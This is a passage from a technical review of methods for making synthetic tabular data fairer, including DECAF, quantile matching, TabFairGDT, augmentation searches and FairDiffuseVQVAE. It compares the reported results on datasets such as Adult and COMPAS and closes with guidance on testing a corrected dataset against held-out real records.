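Conditional fairness removed most of the gap and lowered AUC by 0.038. Demographic parity, the stricter setting, removed nearly all of the rest and lowered AUC by another 0.097. It lowers AUC more because it discards every predictor related to sex, however useful, and in the Adult dataset those include family relationship and working hours. In the graph that Golob and colleagues drew for the same dataset, conditional fairness required cutting four arrows on average, and demographic parity required cutting almost nine.

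Each cut also gives the generators combinations of inputs that were rare in training. When sex is drawn at random, the income generator may receive "woman" together with "husband", a pair it was almost never trained on. Golob and colleagues estimate that a cut of this kind lowers AUC about 2.5 times as much as leaving a link out before training.

The causal method may have contributed little to the result for conditional fairness. In another comparison by van Breugel and colleagues, just dropping the sex column gave an AUC of 0.769 and a gap of 4.4 points.

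### Attempts to reproduce DECAF

For *Replication Study of DECAF* (2022), Wang, Verhagen and colleagues had to rewrite or add large parts of the code because the code they had was incomplete. They reproduced most of the results on how useful the Adult data was. Their fairness results generally agreed with the originals, but the numbers weren't comparable. They could not reproduce a second experiment, in which van Breugel and colleagues added bias to real data and then removed it.

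DECAF did worse in tests by other teams. *CuTS* (2023) introduced a generator that users control with written specifications, and compared it with DECAF using the replication team's code. It reports that models trained on DECAF's parity version of Adult were 66.8% accurate on real records (standard deviation 7 points). Always predicting a low income would have been right about 75% of the time. The gap averaged 8 points (standard deviation 7), compared with 18 for the real data. TabFairGAN and the CuTS generator, neither of which needs a causal graph, reached 79.8% accuracy with a 2-point gap and 82.1% accuracy with a 1-point gap, respectively.

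In the FairX benchmark, Sikder and colleagues measured parity as a ratio, with 1 as the ideal. DECAF raised the ratio between the sexes' rates of favourable predictions from 0.32 to 0.52, and the ratio for race from 0.19 to 0.55. AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.63 for sex and to 0.69 for race. With sex as the protected attribute, the synthetic records scored only 0.07 out of 1 for realism and 0.08 for covering the variety in the real data. A ratio of 0.52 is far from parity, so either the benchmark used one of DECAF's milder settings or the generators had learned too little of the real distribution for the cuts to work as intended.

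*Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (2025) is more favorable to DECAF, reporting that it had the best balance of privacy and fairness among the generators compared on three datasets. Its fairness score was 0.91 on each, compared with 0.93, 0.86 and 0.87 for the real data. But this score is 1 minus the average of three differences between groups, in ROC curves, error rates and true positive rates, so a model that tossed a coin for everyone would get a perfect score.

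The disagreement probably has several causes. DECAF's results depend on the graph and on the list of cuts. *DECAF (DEbiasing CAusal Fairness)*, the software that Kyono and van Breugel released, has a toy graph as its example, so other teams had to reconstruct the Adult experiment. The measures also differ. An AUC of 0.807 on the original Adult data is low compared with the 0.912 that Tiwald and colleagues got with a logistic regression. Van Breugel and colleagues may have calculated the 0.807 from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores, which would make it hard to compare with other papers.

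The quality of the GAN seems to matter most. Golob and colleagues measured how far pairs of columns in the synthetic data differed from the real data, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. With no causal links cut, DECAF scored 0.597 on Adult. When they kept the same causal graph but replaced each column's generator with a small diffusion model, the score was 0.103, so the graph cannot explain DECAF's poor fit.

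*Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues, 2025) cites the replication as showing that DECAF performs poorly at reducing unfairness. The replication team was less harsh in its own summary, attributing much of the difficulty to missing code and an ambiguous description of the method. Still, the evidence shows that an organisation cannot expect to get the published figures from the software as released.

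### The same cuts in better generators

Golob and colleagues tested whether the cuts work outside DECAF by applying them to nine generators, using the Adult and COMPAS datasets. They then tested the resulting classifiers on real people's records. The Adult results below leave out runs in which the uncorrected synthetic data was already nearly useless. The last row covers generators that reproduce noisy counts for selected pairs of columns.

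| Generators | No cuts: gap, AUC | Conditional fairness: gap, AUC | Demographic parity: gap, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal GANs | 16.4 points, 0.770 | 3.6 points, 0.612 | 1.8 points, 0.535 |
| Causal diffusion | 15.9 points, 0.805 | 3.9 points, 0.622 | 2.5 points, 0.493 |
| Pairwise counts | 21.0 points, 0.794 | 12.5 points, 0.737 | 10.3 points, 0.640 |

The cuts reduced the gap in every family. But the data that the causal generators produced for demographic parity was almost useless for predicting income, and a better generator did not help. Golob and colleagues emphasise an average AUC loss of about 0.15 for this setting, but causal diffusion lost 0.31 on Adult. COMPAS was worse in that a gap of 13.7 points remained, even though causal diffusion's AUC fell to 0.515. A model trained on nearly random outcomes can still favour one group by chance.

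Standard fidelity checks would miss this damage. Cutting causal links for demographic parity changed the average distance between real and synthetic pairs of columns by only 0.004. In a table with 15 columns, only 14 of the 105 pairs involve the outcome, so an average over all pairs is a weak measure of whether the data can still train a useful model.

### Related designs

CFGAN, which Xu, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2019, also arranges its two linked generators along a causal graph. One imitates the real data, while the other imitates the data that would result from an intervention, such as setting everyone's sex to "man". One discriminator rewards realism, and a second penalises differences between the results of the interventions. CFGAN can target a total, direct or indirect effect, but it must be retrained to change the target.

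Plečko and Meinshausen's causal data adaptation changes real rows rather than generating new ones. It goes through the graph in causal order and, like Bothmann and colleagues' correction, moves each value to the same rank in the other group's distribution. A woman whose pay is at the 70th percentile among women with her job and experience is assigned pay at the 70th percentile among men with her adjusted job and experience. The analyst can exempt accepted features. The software package *fairadapt* implements the method and includes university admissions data as an example. Because every corrected row still belongs to a real person, the method offers none of the privacy that organisations often want from synthetic data.

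*PreFair* (Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala, 2022) combines a causal fairness rule with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. It builds on MST, a generator that measures noisy counts for selected pairs of columns. PreFair never selects a pair that would connect the protected attribute to the outcome by a path that avoids the accepted features. Leaving out a pair uses none of the privacy budget.

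In the tests reported in *CuTS*, the faster version of PreFair reached 80.2% accuracy on Adult under strong privacy, with a 4-point gap. On COMPAS it left a gap of 11 points, compared with 13 for the real data. The slower version sometimes ran for more than a week without finishing.

Golob and colleagues extended PreFair's approach to demographic parity and to two more generators, with the results shown in the last row of their results above. They suggest that the gap fell less there because these generators' graphs had fewer links to remove. It probably also fell less because of where the links were removed. Leaving out the pair of sex and occupation breaks the path from sex to income but keeps the link between occupation and income. Shuffling the sex column has the same effect.

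Most newer causal generators are built for other purposes. *TabSCM* (2026) fits a causal graph with decision trees and diffusion models and uses it to produce realistic records, including extra ones for rare classes. This helps with under-representation but not with historical bias.

Nagesh and colleagues had a language model write patient records, and revised the prompts until each batch met their fairness and quality checks. Their only dataset has 299 heart-failure patients. They report that combining the synthetic data with a predictor based on causal data adaptation cut the direct effect of sex on predictions by more than 70%, from 0.7 percentage points to 0.2. The total gap, however, had a standard deviation of more than 5 points, and the sample is too small to show whether the method works. Some sex differences in survival may also have medical causes rather than reflect discrimination,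 so it is unclear how much of the effect should be removed.

### Errors in the graph

People usually draw the graph by hand, and different mistakes have different consequences.

A missing arrow can leave discrimination in place. If the analyst forgets sex → occupation, the graph implies that occupation is unrelated to sex, so the rule for demographic parity keeps occupation → pay. The synthetic table then looks fair because the generator gives technical jobs to men and women equally often, but models trained on it still favour men when applied to real people. The analyst can catch this without a better graph by training a model to predict sex from the real values of the columns that still affect the outcome. If that model does better than guessing, the cuts are incomplete.

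An unnecessary arrow mainly reduces accuracy. If the analyst draws sex → age when the two are unrelated, the rule removes age as a predictor for no benefit. An arrow pointing the wrong way is often harmless because the rule depends on which columns are related, not on which causes which. In the pay example, reversing the arrow between occupation and experience would not change any of the cuts. Direction does matter for measuring how much of a gap is direct and how much is indirect.

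A hidden common cause can have the same effect as a missing arrow. Suppose a table records race and school but not neighbourhood, which is linked to both. Without an arrow between race and school, the generator makes them independent. Adding that arrow solves the problem for demographic parity, even though race does not determine the school.

No such repair works for measuring discrimination. Suppose ambition, which nobody recorded, helps people get technical jobs and also raises their pay. If women need more ambition than men to get those jobs, the women in them will be more ambitious on average than the men. Comparing men's and women's pay within technical jobs will then understate the direct effect of sex on pay.

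### Criteria that depend on true outcomes

DECAF's approach does not extend to equal opportunity or equalized odds, which compare people with the same true outcome. Suppose half of each sex is over 40, and the chance of high pay is 20%, plus 30 percentage points for men and 30 for people over 40. A model that selects only the people over 40, and all of them, selects half of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity. But 71% of the women with high pay are over 40, compared with 62% of the men, because being over 40 raises the chance of high pay from 20% to 50% for women and from 50% to 80% for men, a larger proportional increase for women. The model therefore has a higher true positive rate for women.

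As long as sex affects real outcomes, any other cause of the outcome generally becomes related to sex among people who have the same outcome. A graphical rule for equalized odds would therefore have to cut every cause of the outcome, leaving only the outcome's consequences as predictors. A lender has to decide before a loan is repaid, so it can't use a consequence of repayment, such as a better credit score.

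To meet these criteria with useful predictors, a generator must balance the strengths of the links, which cutting them cannot do. CuTS balances them by training a classifier on the generated rows at each step, measuring its errors for each group on reference data, and adjusting the generator to make those errors more similar across groups.

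## Changing what a trained generator samples

A trained generator can produce records in different proportions from those it learned. An analyst can request more records of one kind, or change how the generator draws the outcome column, to strengthen or weaken the correction without retraining it. DECAF's cuts can also be changed without retraining, but they depend on a causal graph. Other methods of this kind need only the protected attribute and the outcome column.

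### Adding records for scarce combinations

One option is to generate extra records for scarce combinations of group and outcome, such as high-earning women, and add them to the real data. In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) worked out when this helps. They measure fairness by equal opportunity, which cutting causal links cannot usefully achieve, and assume the model doesn't use the protected attribute. They show that unequal base rates and unequal group sizes can each lower one group's true positive rate.

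They call unequal base rates "prevalence imbalance". Suppose 200 people have similar features, and 35 men and 35 women among them have high incomes. A model trained on this data gives all 200 a score of 35%, so at the usual 50% cutoff it misses all 70 high earners. In the table as a whole, 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. An analyst who wants to raise the women's rate to 30% by adding only high-earning women has to multiply their number by the ratio of the groups' odds:

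OR = (0.30 / 0.70) / (0.11 / 0.89) = 3.47

If the generator works well, the 35 high-earning women in this part of the table become about 121. Now 156 of the 286 people with these features have high incomes, and the score rises to about 55%, above the cutoff. Ma and colleagues give the general formula:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(1 + (OR − 1) × ω)

The log-odds of a score p are log(p / (1 − p)), and ω is the women's share of the high earners with those features. In the example, ω is 0.5, so the odds rise from 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54 to 0.54 × 2.23 = 1.20, a score of 54.6%. The score would stay at 35% if all the high earners with these features were men, and rise to 65% if they were all women.

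The correction doesn't lower any scores, so the model predicts high incomes for more men as well as more women. The gap in true positive rates narrows only if women make up a larger share of the high earners just below the old cutoff than of high earners in general. Ma and colleagues assume this, and they also assume that men's true positive rate stays at least as high as women's after the correction.

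The same formula applies to a model that uses sex as an input, with ω equal to 1 for every woman and 0 for every man. Adding the records therefore has the same effect as lowering the women's cutoff from 50% to 22% and leaving the men's unchanged.

Unequal group sizes can cause a gap even when the base rates match. Suppose that, among people with a certain set of features, 80% of women and 30% of men repay their loans. If the data has 90 such men and 10 such women, the model gives them all a score of 35%. With equal numbers of men and women, the score would be 55%. Adding women raises the score here because women with these features repay more often than men do. It would lower the score if they repaid less often, so equalizing group sizes can hurt a group with a much lower base rate.

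Full balancing removes both imbalances by giving all four combinations of group and outcome the same number of records. In Adult, this would take about 21,000 synthetic records of high-earning women, nearly 12 for each real one. It would also raise the share of high incomes to 50%, so a model trained on the result would overestimate most people's chances of a high income. Ma and colleagues prove that full balancing narrows the gap under their conditions if the generator is accurate enough. The generator's errors matter most in the combinations that need the most new records, which also have the fewest real examples to learn from.

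Full balancing can leave a gap even with a perfect generator, because it changes the number of high-earning men and women but not how their features differ. It also does not produce demographic parity, because matching outcome rates makes a table only "naively fair".

### Choosing how many records to add

Since full balancing is seldom the best mixture, Ma and colleagues propose a search for a better one, called Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation (ACASA):

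1. Split the real records into several parts. Hold back each part in turn and fit the generators to the rest.
2. Start with no synthetic records, then try adding or removing some for one combination at a time.
3. Train a classifier on each mixture, and measure its error and its gap in true positive rates on the real records held back.
4. Discard any mixture that raises the error by more than a set allowance. Adopt the one with the smallest gap if it improves enough on the current mixture.
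5. When no single change helps, search the nearby mixtures, and stop if none of them helps either.

The generators need fitting only once for each split, so trying another mixture only requires drawing new samples and training a new classifier. But the search chooses the mixture based on that type of classifier, and a different type of model might need a different mixture.

Ma and colleagues tested the search in a simulation with 2,000 positive and 3,000 negative records from one group, and 1,000 positive and 3,000 negative from the other. They compared weighting the real records to two methods that create new ones. SMOTE places each new record at a random point between two similar real ones, and ADASYN is a variant that creates more records where the classes are hard to separate. A logistic regression trained on the raw data had a gap of 28.0 points and was 61.9% accurate.

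| Method | Full balancing: gap, accuracy | Adaptive search: gap, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on real records | 23.6 points, 73.5% | 16.7 points, 73.1% |
| SMOTE | 21.4 points, 75.6% | 14.5 points, 75.3% |
| ADASYN | 20.6 points, 75.8% | 15.3 points, 75.2% |

Most of the improvement came from choosing the mixture. Searching with weights alone narrowed the gap by 11.3 points, and using SMOTE instead narrowed it by another 2.2. The accuracy figures favor every correction because the test data had equal numbers of all four combinations, while only a third of the training records were positive. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on the original data may be more accurate on data with the original proportions.

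They also tried the search on COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute and reoffending within two years as the outcome. Over 100 random splits, full balancing narrowed the gap in true positive rates, and the adaptive search narrowed it further, mostly in its first step. A true positive here appears to be someone the model correctly flags as a reoffender, so the correction works largely by flagging more women. Whether that is fairer depends on what happens to the people flagged.

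### Are the added records redundant or invalid?

Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, argue against adding any synthetic records with a rare outcome, such as a surgical complication. They do not focus on differences between groups. They call a synthetic record valid if most real people with its features have the rare outcome.

Researchers usually check whether a synthetic record fits the rare outcome by finding the most similar real record in the training data. SMOTE builds each record from two real ones with the rare outcome, so the most similar record is often one of those two, and the synthetic record passes automatically. Hassanat and colleagues instead fitted each method to half of the data and compared its records with the other half. On three clinical datasets, 30, 14 and 19 of the 91 methods they tested passed the usual check,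 but none passed theirs.

However, real records fail the same check about as often as records from the best generators. When Hassanat and colleagues applied it to real cases of the rare outcome, 18% to 84% failed, depending on the dataset. The failure rate therefore mostly reflects how much the two outcomes overlap in the data. Synthetic records are valid when the overlap is small, but an ordinary classifier already does well on such data without them. A classifier needs help when the overlap is large, and then most of the synthetic records are invalid. The median gain in F1 score from synthetic records was less than 0.01 over the best of three simple alternatives: doing nothing, weighting the rare outcome or moving the cutoff. Most methods also made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

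Hassanat and colleagues prove that adding synthetic records shifts a model's log-odds by a constant plus a term that varies with a person's features. Weighting the rare outcome would produce the same constant shift without synthetic records. They consider the varying term harmful, and it disappears only if the synthetic records have the same features as real cases.

The formula for prevalence imbalance is a special case of this result. Adding only high-earning women deliberately changes the mix of features among high earners, and the varying term narrows the gap between women and men. A single weight for everyone with the rare outcome cannot change that mix, so this method should be compared with a separate weight for each combination of group and outcome. Ma and colleagues agree that such weights are equivalent to adding records from a perfect generator, and in their simulation SMOTE beat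 the weights by only about two points.

The validity check also treats the recorded outcomes as true. If discrimination kept qualified women out of well-paid jobs, a corrected dataset should include high-earning women whose features were associated with low pay in the real records, and the check would reject them. The check can therefore detect a poor generator but not whether a correction for historical bias is right. For an ordinary table, an analyst should try weights first, since they are simpler and give most of the benefit.

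### A medical-image case

The case for synthetic records is stronger when a group has few real examples and its cases look different from those of other groups. Psoriasis, for instance, is often salmon pink on light skin but greyish or violet on dark skin. *FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,150 skin images showing five diseases, and only 10.6% of the images showed dark skin. Giving those images more weight would not show a classifier any new examples.

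Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model that sampled rare combinations of skin tone and disease more often. Physicians chose which image in each pair better showed the disease, and the model was then trained further to produce images like the ones they chose. The table gives the results for an image classifier trained with different additions to its training data, where lower scores are fairer.

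| Training images | Demographic parity violation | Equal opportunity violation |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 18.22 | 7.56 |
| Real and ordinary Stable Diffusion | 25.04 | 8.19 |
| Real and FairGen | 4.51 | 2.70 |

Adding images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, made the classifier less fair. FairGen's improvement may not come entirely from its images, because Li and colleagues also reweighted the classifier's training. Equal opportunity is the more relevant measure here because diseases occur at different rates in different groups.

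In blinded comparisons with real images, experts judged the generated image a better match for the disease 85% of the time for skin, 55% for chest X-rays and 25% for brain scans. FairGen addresses under-representation but not historical bias. If doctors had often misdiagnosed a disease on dark skin, the generator would learn to produce images with the same wrong labels. FairGen also sets the balance during the generator's training, so changing it could require retraining.

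### Matching the groups' probabilities

Quantile matching keeps all the synthetic people and changes only the outcomes of the disadvantaged group. Krchova and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Generate a synthetic table that includes the protected attribute.
2. Train a classifier on that table to estimate each synthetic person's probability of a high income.
3. Take 100 evenly spaced quantiles of the women's probabilities and the same quantiles of the men's, and fit a linear function that maps the women's to the men's.
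4. Apply the function to each woman's probability, and redraw her income using the result.

For example, if the median probability is 22% for men and 4% for women, a woman at the women's median moves from 4% to about 22%. A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far she moves:

new probability = λ × matched probability + (1 − λ) × original probability

At λ = 0.5 she gets 13%. Changing λ only requires redrawing the women's incomes. The standard method raises the women's rate to the men's, so the total number of high incomes grows, as in the 30% version of the 1,000-person table. Krchova and colleagues note that an analyst can instead lower the men's probabilities or adjust those of both groups.

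Unlike reweighing, quantile matching aims to equalise the groups' whole distributions of probabilities, so that the same share of each group is above any cutoff a lender might choose. Krchova and colleagues tested several strengths. These are the results for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, with the gap averaged over 101 cutoffs as before:

| Training data | Adult: average gap, AUC | Dutch census: average gap, AUC |
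|---|---|---|
| Real | 19.8 points, 0.929 | 28.9 points, 0.913 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0 | 19.8 points, 0.920 | 29.1 points, 0.911 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.25 | 14.4 points, 0.917 | 21.5 points, 0.909 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.5 | 9.4 points, 0.911 | 14.2 points, 0.901 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.75 | 4.9 points, 0.901 | 6.8 points, 0.885 |
| Synthetic, λ = 1 | 1.3 points, 0.889 | 1.8 points, 0.862 |

The gap shrinks almost in proportion to λ, so an analyst who wants to halve it can start with λ = 0.5. An analyst can't choose the weight of a GAN's fairness penalty this way. AUC falls faster as the gap closes. On Adult, switching to synthetic data lowered AUC by 0.009, the first half of the correction lowered it by another 0.009, and the second half lowered it by 0.022.

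### Whether the models could use sex

These results depend on whether the downstream models had the sex column, which Krchova and colleagues do not state directly. Sex is not among the two columns they list as removed from Adult, which are a survey weight and a duplicate of education. The example of a corrected table in their conference slides also still has its protected attribute.

The Dutch results also make it almost certain that Krchova and colleagues' models used sex to make predictions. When men are ahead at every cutoff, the gap between men and women averaged over all cutoffs equals the difference between their average scores. If a model uses sex and estimates probabilities accurately, that difference matches the difference in base rates, about 30 points in the Dutch census. Krchova and colleagues' models had gaps of about 29 points when trained on the real data. In *TABFAIRGDT*,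 a model trained on the same census without the sex column had a gap of only 18.8 points, though this was measured at a single cutoff.

Suppose a table has equal numbers of men and women. Half of the men are managers and half are clerks, while half of the women are clerks and half are cleaners. The chance of repaying a loan depends only on the person's job. Quantile matching gives female clerks the managers' repayment rate and female cleaners the clerks' repayment rate.

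| Job | Original rate | Corrected rate, men | Corrected rate, women | Score from a model without sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 40% | 40% | no women | 40% |
| Clerk | 20% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Cleaner | 10% | no men | 20% | 20% |

A model that uses sex learns the corrected rates, and at a cutoff of 35% it approves half of the men and half of the women. A model that doesn't use sex can learn only one rate for each job. At the same cutoff it approves half of the men and no women, as it would have before the correction. The difference between the groups' average scores falls from 15 points to 10, instead of to zero.

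Quantile matching works by giving a woman a higher score than a man with the same job. A lender that is not allowed to use sex in its decisions would lose much of the benefit.

### TabularARGN

MOSTLY AI, the company behind quantile matching, also offers the method as an option in its generator, which *TabularARGN* (Tiwald, Krchova and colleagues, 2025) describes. Before training, the generator converts every column into categories, for example by dividing ages into ranges. For each batch of training rows, it puts the columns in a new random order and learns to predict each column from only the ones before it. Because the order varies, a user can later fix the values of any columns and generate the rest.

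This flexibility lets the generator sample the outcome last, after the protected attribute and all the features, and adjust the outcome's probabilities at that point. According to MOSTLY AI's *Fair synthetic data*, a user chooses one outcome column and one or more protected attributes when generating a dataset. The user can change either choice by generating a new sample, without retraining the generator.

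*TABFAIRGDT* tested TabularARGN at full strength with a downstream model that was not given the protected attribute. The gap on real records fell from 17.8 points to 7.1 on Adult, but only from 18.8 to 14.4 on the Dutch census. Krchova and colleagues had reached gaps of 1 to 2 points on both datasets. Their smaller gaps would be expected if their models used sex as an input.

### Resampling the leaves of a decision tree

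The *TABFAIRGDT* paper introduces TabFairGDT, a generator that corrects bias without using sex to set the outcome. It generates the columns one at a time with decision trees. Each tree uses the columns generated so far to sort people into small groups called leaves, and each leaf stores how often every value of the next column occurs there. The generator assigns each synthetic person to a leaf and draws a value from that leaf's frequencies. It generates all the features first, then the protected attribute, sex, and finally the outcome, using a tree based only on the features.

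The correction changes some leaves of that last tree. Suppose a table has 500 men and 500 women, and one leaf contains 50 of the men and 10 of the women. Of these 60 people, 33 have high incomes, so the tree predicts a high income for everyone in the leaf. Reversing the prediction lowers the share of men predicted to have high incomes by 10 percentage points and the share of women by 2, which narrows the gap by 8 points. The tree then gets 27 of the 60 people right instead of 33. In a leaf with the same numbers of men and women but 54 high earners, reversing the prediction would narrow the gap just as much but reduce the number of correct predictions by 48 instead of 6.

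The method chooses the leaves that narrow the gap most for each correct prediction lost, and stops when the tree's predictions have no gap. It then changes the probability p of a high income in each chosen leaf:

new probability = (1 − λ) × p + λ × (1 − p)

At λ = 1, the leaf's probability changes from 55% to 45%. At λ = 0.5, every chosen leaf has a probability of 50%. The paper's example is inconsistent with this formula at λ = 1, because it reduces a probability of 80% to zero, while the formula gives 20%.

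The change from 55% to 45% makes a model with a 50% cutoff reject everyone in the leaf. It has no effect at a cutoff of 40%, so a lender that doesn't use a 50% cutoff may get little benefit from it. The change also narrows the gap between men and women in the outcome column by only 0.8 points. The corrected table can therefore still look unfair while producing fairer predictions at a 50% cutoff, which is the opposite of naively fair data.

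*TABFAIRGDT* compared several generators on six datasets, with λ set to 1 for methods that had such a parameter. The downstream model was LightGBM, which also uses many decision trees, and the tests used real records. The protected attribute was sex in every dataset except Bank marketing, where it was marital status. Utah and Alabama are newer census tables of income. Each cell gives the gap in points, then AUC.

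| Dataset | Real data | TabFairGDT | TabularARGN | TabFairGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 17.8, 0.926 | 7.8, 0.906 | 7.1, 0.901 | 4.3, 0.830 |
| Dutch census | 18.8, 0.896 | 6.2, 0.873 | 14.4, 0.887 | 16.3, 0.883 |
| Bank marketing | 3.8, 0.931 | 2.5, 0.919 | 1.9, 0.911 | 7.1, 0.716 |
| KDD census | 4.6, 0.948 | 2.0, 0.935 | 3.5, 0.934 | 18.1, 0.827 |
| Utah | 19.6, 0.889 | 12.8, 0.870 | 13.6, 0.874 | 8.6, 0.840 |
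| Alabama | 11.1, 0.857 | 6.6, 0.844 | 3.8, 0.838 | 2.5, 0.822 |

On average, TabFairGDT narrowed the gap by 48% and TabularARGN by 42%, and each lowered AUC by just under 2%. Each left a smaller gap than the other on three of the six datasets, so neither is clearly better. TabFairGAN left the smallest gap of the three on Adult, Utah and Alabama, but it widened the gap on the bank data and the KDD census, where only 12% and 6% of people have the favourable outcome.

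TabFairGDT's large lead on the Dutch census is more likely due to the downstream model in this comparison having no sex column than to TabFairGDT's handling of categories. Quantile matching gives men and women with the same features different outcomes, which a model without that column can only average. TabFairGDT changes the outcome for everyone in a leaf, so such a model can learn the change. The paper credits the handling of categories because the dataset has no numerical columns, but Krchova and colleagues used quantile matching on the same dataset and removed nearly all the gap.

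TabFairGDT is also fast, taking about 1 second to fit and sample on an ordinary processor for a table with 10 columns and 10,000 rows. TabularARGN took 11 seconds and TabFairGAN 72 seconds with a graphics processor. For a table with 500 columns and 50,000 rows, TabFairGDT took 18 minutes and TabularARGN took 49. Retraining on small tables is so fast that avoiding it saves little time.

Generating sex after the features also prevents some impossible records. According to *TABFAIRGDT*, the real Adult data has no men recorded as "wife" or women recorded as "husband". TabFairGDT produced none either, but TabularARGN, TabFairGAN and CuTS did. Such records can make a downstream model look fairer by disrupting what it learns, and in medical data they could list a condition the patient cannot have.

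### Drawing the protected attribute evenly

*FairDiffuseVQVAE* changes how often the generator produces each group. It trains an autoencoder, which compresses each row into a few codes from a fixed list and reconstructs the row from them. A diffusion model then learns to refine the reconstruction, given the person's sex. To generate a row, the method picks "man" or "woman" with equal probability, decodes random codes into a rough row, and refines it for that sex in 50 steps.

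The paper claims that drawing equal numbers of men and women gives demographic parity "by construction", but equal group sizes do not make outcome rates equal. If the diffusion model has learned Adult's rates of 30% for men and 11% for women, drawing 500 of each reproduces the uncorrected 1,000-person table, with its 19-point gap.

The paper's own formula leads to the same conclusion. For any predictor, it gives the gap as the difference between the average prediction for generated men and the average for generated women. The share of rows that describe women doesn't appear in the formula. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* says the gap shrinks because a technique called guidance brings the two groups' distributions closer together. At each refinement step, guidance combines an estimate that uses sex with one that ignores it:

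combined estimate = estimate without sex + w × (estimate with sex − estimate without sex)

Setting w = 1 gives the estimate that uses sex, and all the reported experiments use this value. The method allows only values of 1 or more, and larger values push the groups further apart. As a rough illustration, suppose the estimated probability of a high income is 24% when sex is ignored, and 30% for men and 11% for women when it is used. At w = 1.5, the estimates become 33% for men and 4.5% for women. A value of 0.5 would bring them closer, to 27% and 17.5%. At w = 0, sex would have no influence on this step. If the autoencoder also ignored sex, the result would be like shuffling the sex column, which does not remove the gap in predictions for real people.

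Even so, models trained on the synthetic data had smaller gaps between groups on real records. The paper measures these gaps by the ratio of the groups' rates of favourable predictions, where 1 is parity. It also compares the method's AUC with that of TabSyn, a diffusion model with no fairness step.

| Dataset | Ratio, real data | Ratio, FairDiffuseVQVAE | AUC, TabSyn | AUC, FairDiffuseVQVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
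| Adult | 0.309 | 0.533 | 0.911 | 0.826 |
| Bank marketing | 0.402 | 0.687 | 0.919 | 0.689 |
| COMPAS | 0.675 | 0.885 | 0.749 | 0.609 |

The ratio on Adult is still far from parity, and the highest ratio comes with the lowest AUC. The synthetic data also matched individual columns poorly, with average errors of 17% to 23%, compared with 1% to 3% for TabSyn. The generator probably lost much of the relationship between people's features and their outcomes, and a model that learns less about outcomes often treats groups more equally. Starting from random codes may contribute, since real rows do not use every combination of codes equally often. The ratios also varied widely across three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.24.

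FairTGAN, a GAN with a fairness penalty, did better on Adult in the same comparison, with a ratio of 0.554 and an AUC of 0.881. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* lists the lack of a theoretical fairness guarantee as a limitation, which contradicts the claim of parity by construction.

Drawing the groups evenly does correct group-size imbalance, and so may raise a small group's true positive rate.

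## Testing a corrected dataset before use

A generator that works in a published experiment may still fail on an organisation's own records, and the experiment may not have covered fairness. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) examined seven works on generating tables and found that only two evaluated fairness.

An organisation should therefore run its own tests and prepare for them before fitting the generator. It sets aside some of its real records, perhaps 30%, as a holdout and keeps them away from both the generator and the downstream models. At the same stage, it decides on the largest gap it will accept, so that the results can't influence the standard.

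The analyst then generates two synthetic tables, one with the correction and one without it. Most methods can produce both. To make the uncorrected table, the analyst can run quantile matching at strength 0, run DECAF with no cuts, or, for a GAN with a fairness penalty, use a copy saved before the penalty begins.

### Comparing columns and pairs of columns

The uncorrected synthetic table helps separate accidental changes from intended ones. Suppose men's and women's rates of high income differ by 19 percentage points in the real records, 14 in the uncorrected table and 1 in the corrected one. The correction removed 13 points. The other 5 disappeared because the generator didn't fully learn the link between sex and income, and it has probably missed other links too.

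The analyst first compares the two synthetic tables one column at a time, checking how often each category occurs and how numerical values are spread. The analyst then compares pairs of columns, using a measure such as total variation. Before looking at the results, the analyst lists the pairs that the correction should change, such as sex and income. A difference between the tables in any other pair is a side effect.

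Some differences between the real and synthetic records are due to chance. Splitting the real records at random and measuring the distance between the halves gives a rough idea of how large these differences are. The analyst should do this separately for each group, because small samples vary more.

An average over all pairs of columns can hide serious damage, so the pairs that include the outcome need separate figures. The university's table also showed that checking two columns at a time can miss changes within departments. Comparing outcome rates by sex within each department, or within each category of any other accepted feature, would reveal these changes.

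### Precision and recall of the records

A synthetic table can match the real one on single columns and pairs of columns but still contain impossible people or leave out some kinds of real people. Two measures help detect these problems: precision, the share of synthetic records that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real records that resemble synthetic ones. One way to calculate precision is to draw a circle around each real record that reaches, for example, its fifth-nearest real neighbour, then count the synthetic records that fall inside any circle. For recall, the circles are drawn around the synthetic records, and the real records inside them are counted.

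In the Adult experiments by van Breugel and colleagues, even the original data fell short of 1, scoring 0.92 for precision and 0.94 for recall. A plain GAN scored 0.61 and 0.44. But precision and recall can stay high even when the outcome column becomes less useful. When the researchers cut links in DECAF for demographic parity, precision stayed at 0.78 and recall fell only from 0.92 to 0.88, while AUC fell from 0.781 to 0.672.

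The real records in this comparison should come from the holdout, because a generator that copied its training records would get perfect precision against them. Hassanat and colleagues tested this on synthetic records of rare outcomes. They hid some real cases before generation and used them to estimate how many synthetic records were invalid. Checks against the training data underestimated the invalid records in 96% to 99% of the combinations they tried. Checks against other withheld records were off by only 0.04 to 0.05 on average.

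Precision and recall also need to be calculated separately for each group. If the correction changes only the outcome, leaving the outcome column out of the calculation keeps intended changes from counting as errors.

### Training models and testing them on real people

The analyst trains models on the corrected table and measures their accuracy and fairness on the holdout. A sensible minimum is three types of model, such as logistic regression, a method that combines many decision trees, and a neural network. Testing only one can mislead, because a model that has learned little may have a small fairness gap whatever the data contains. The analyst should train each type with and without the protected attribute, since quantile matching works much better when models can use it.

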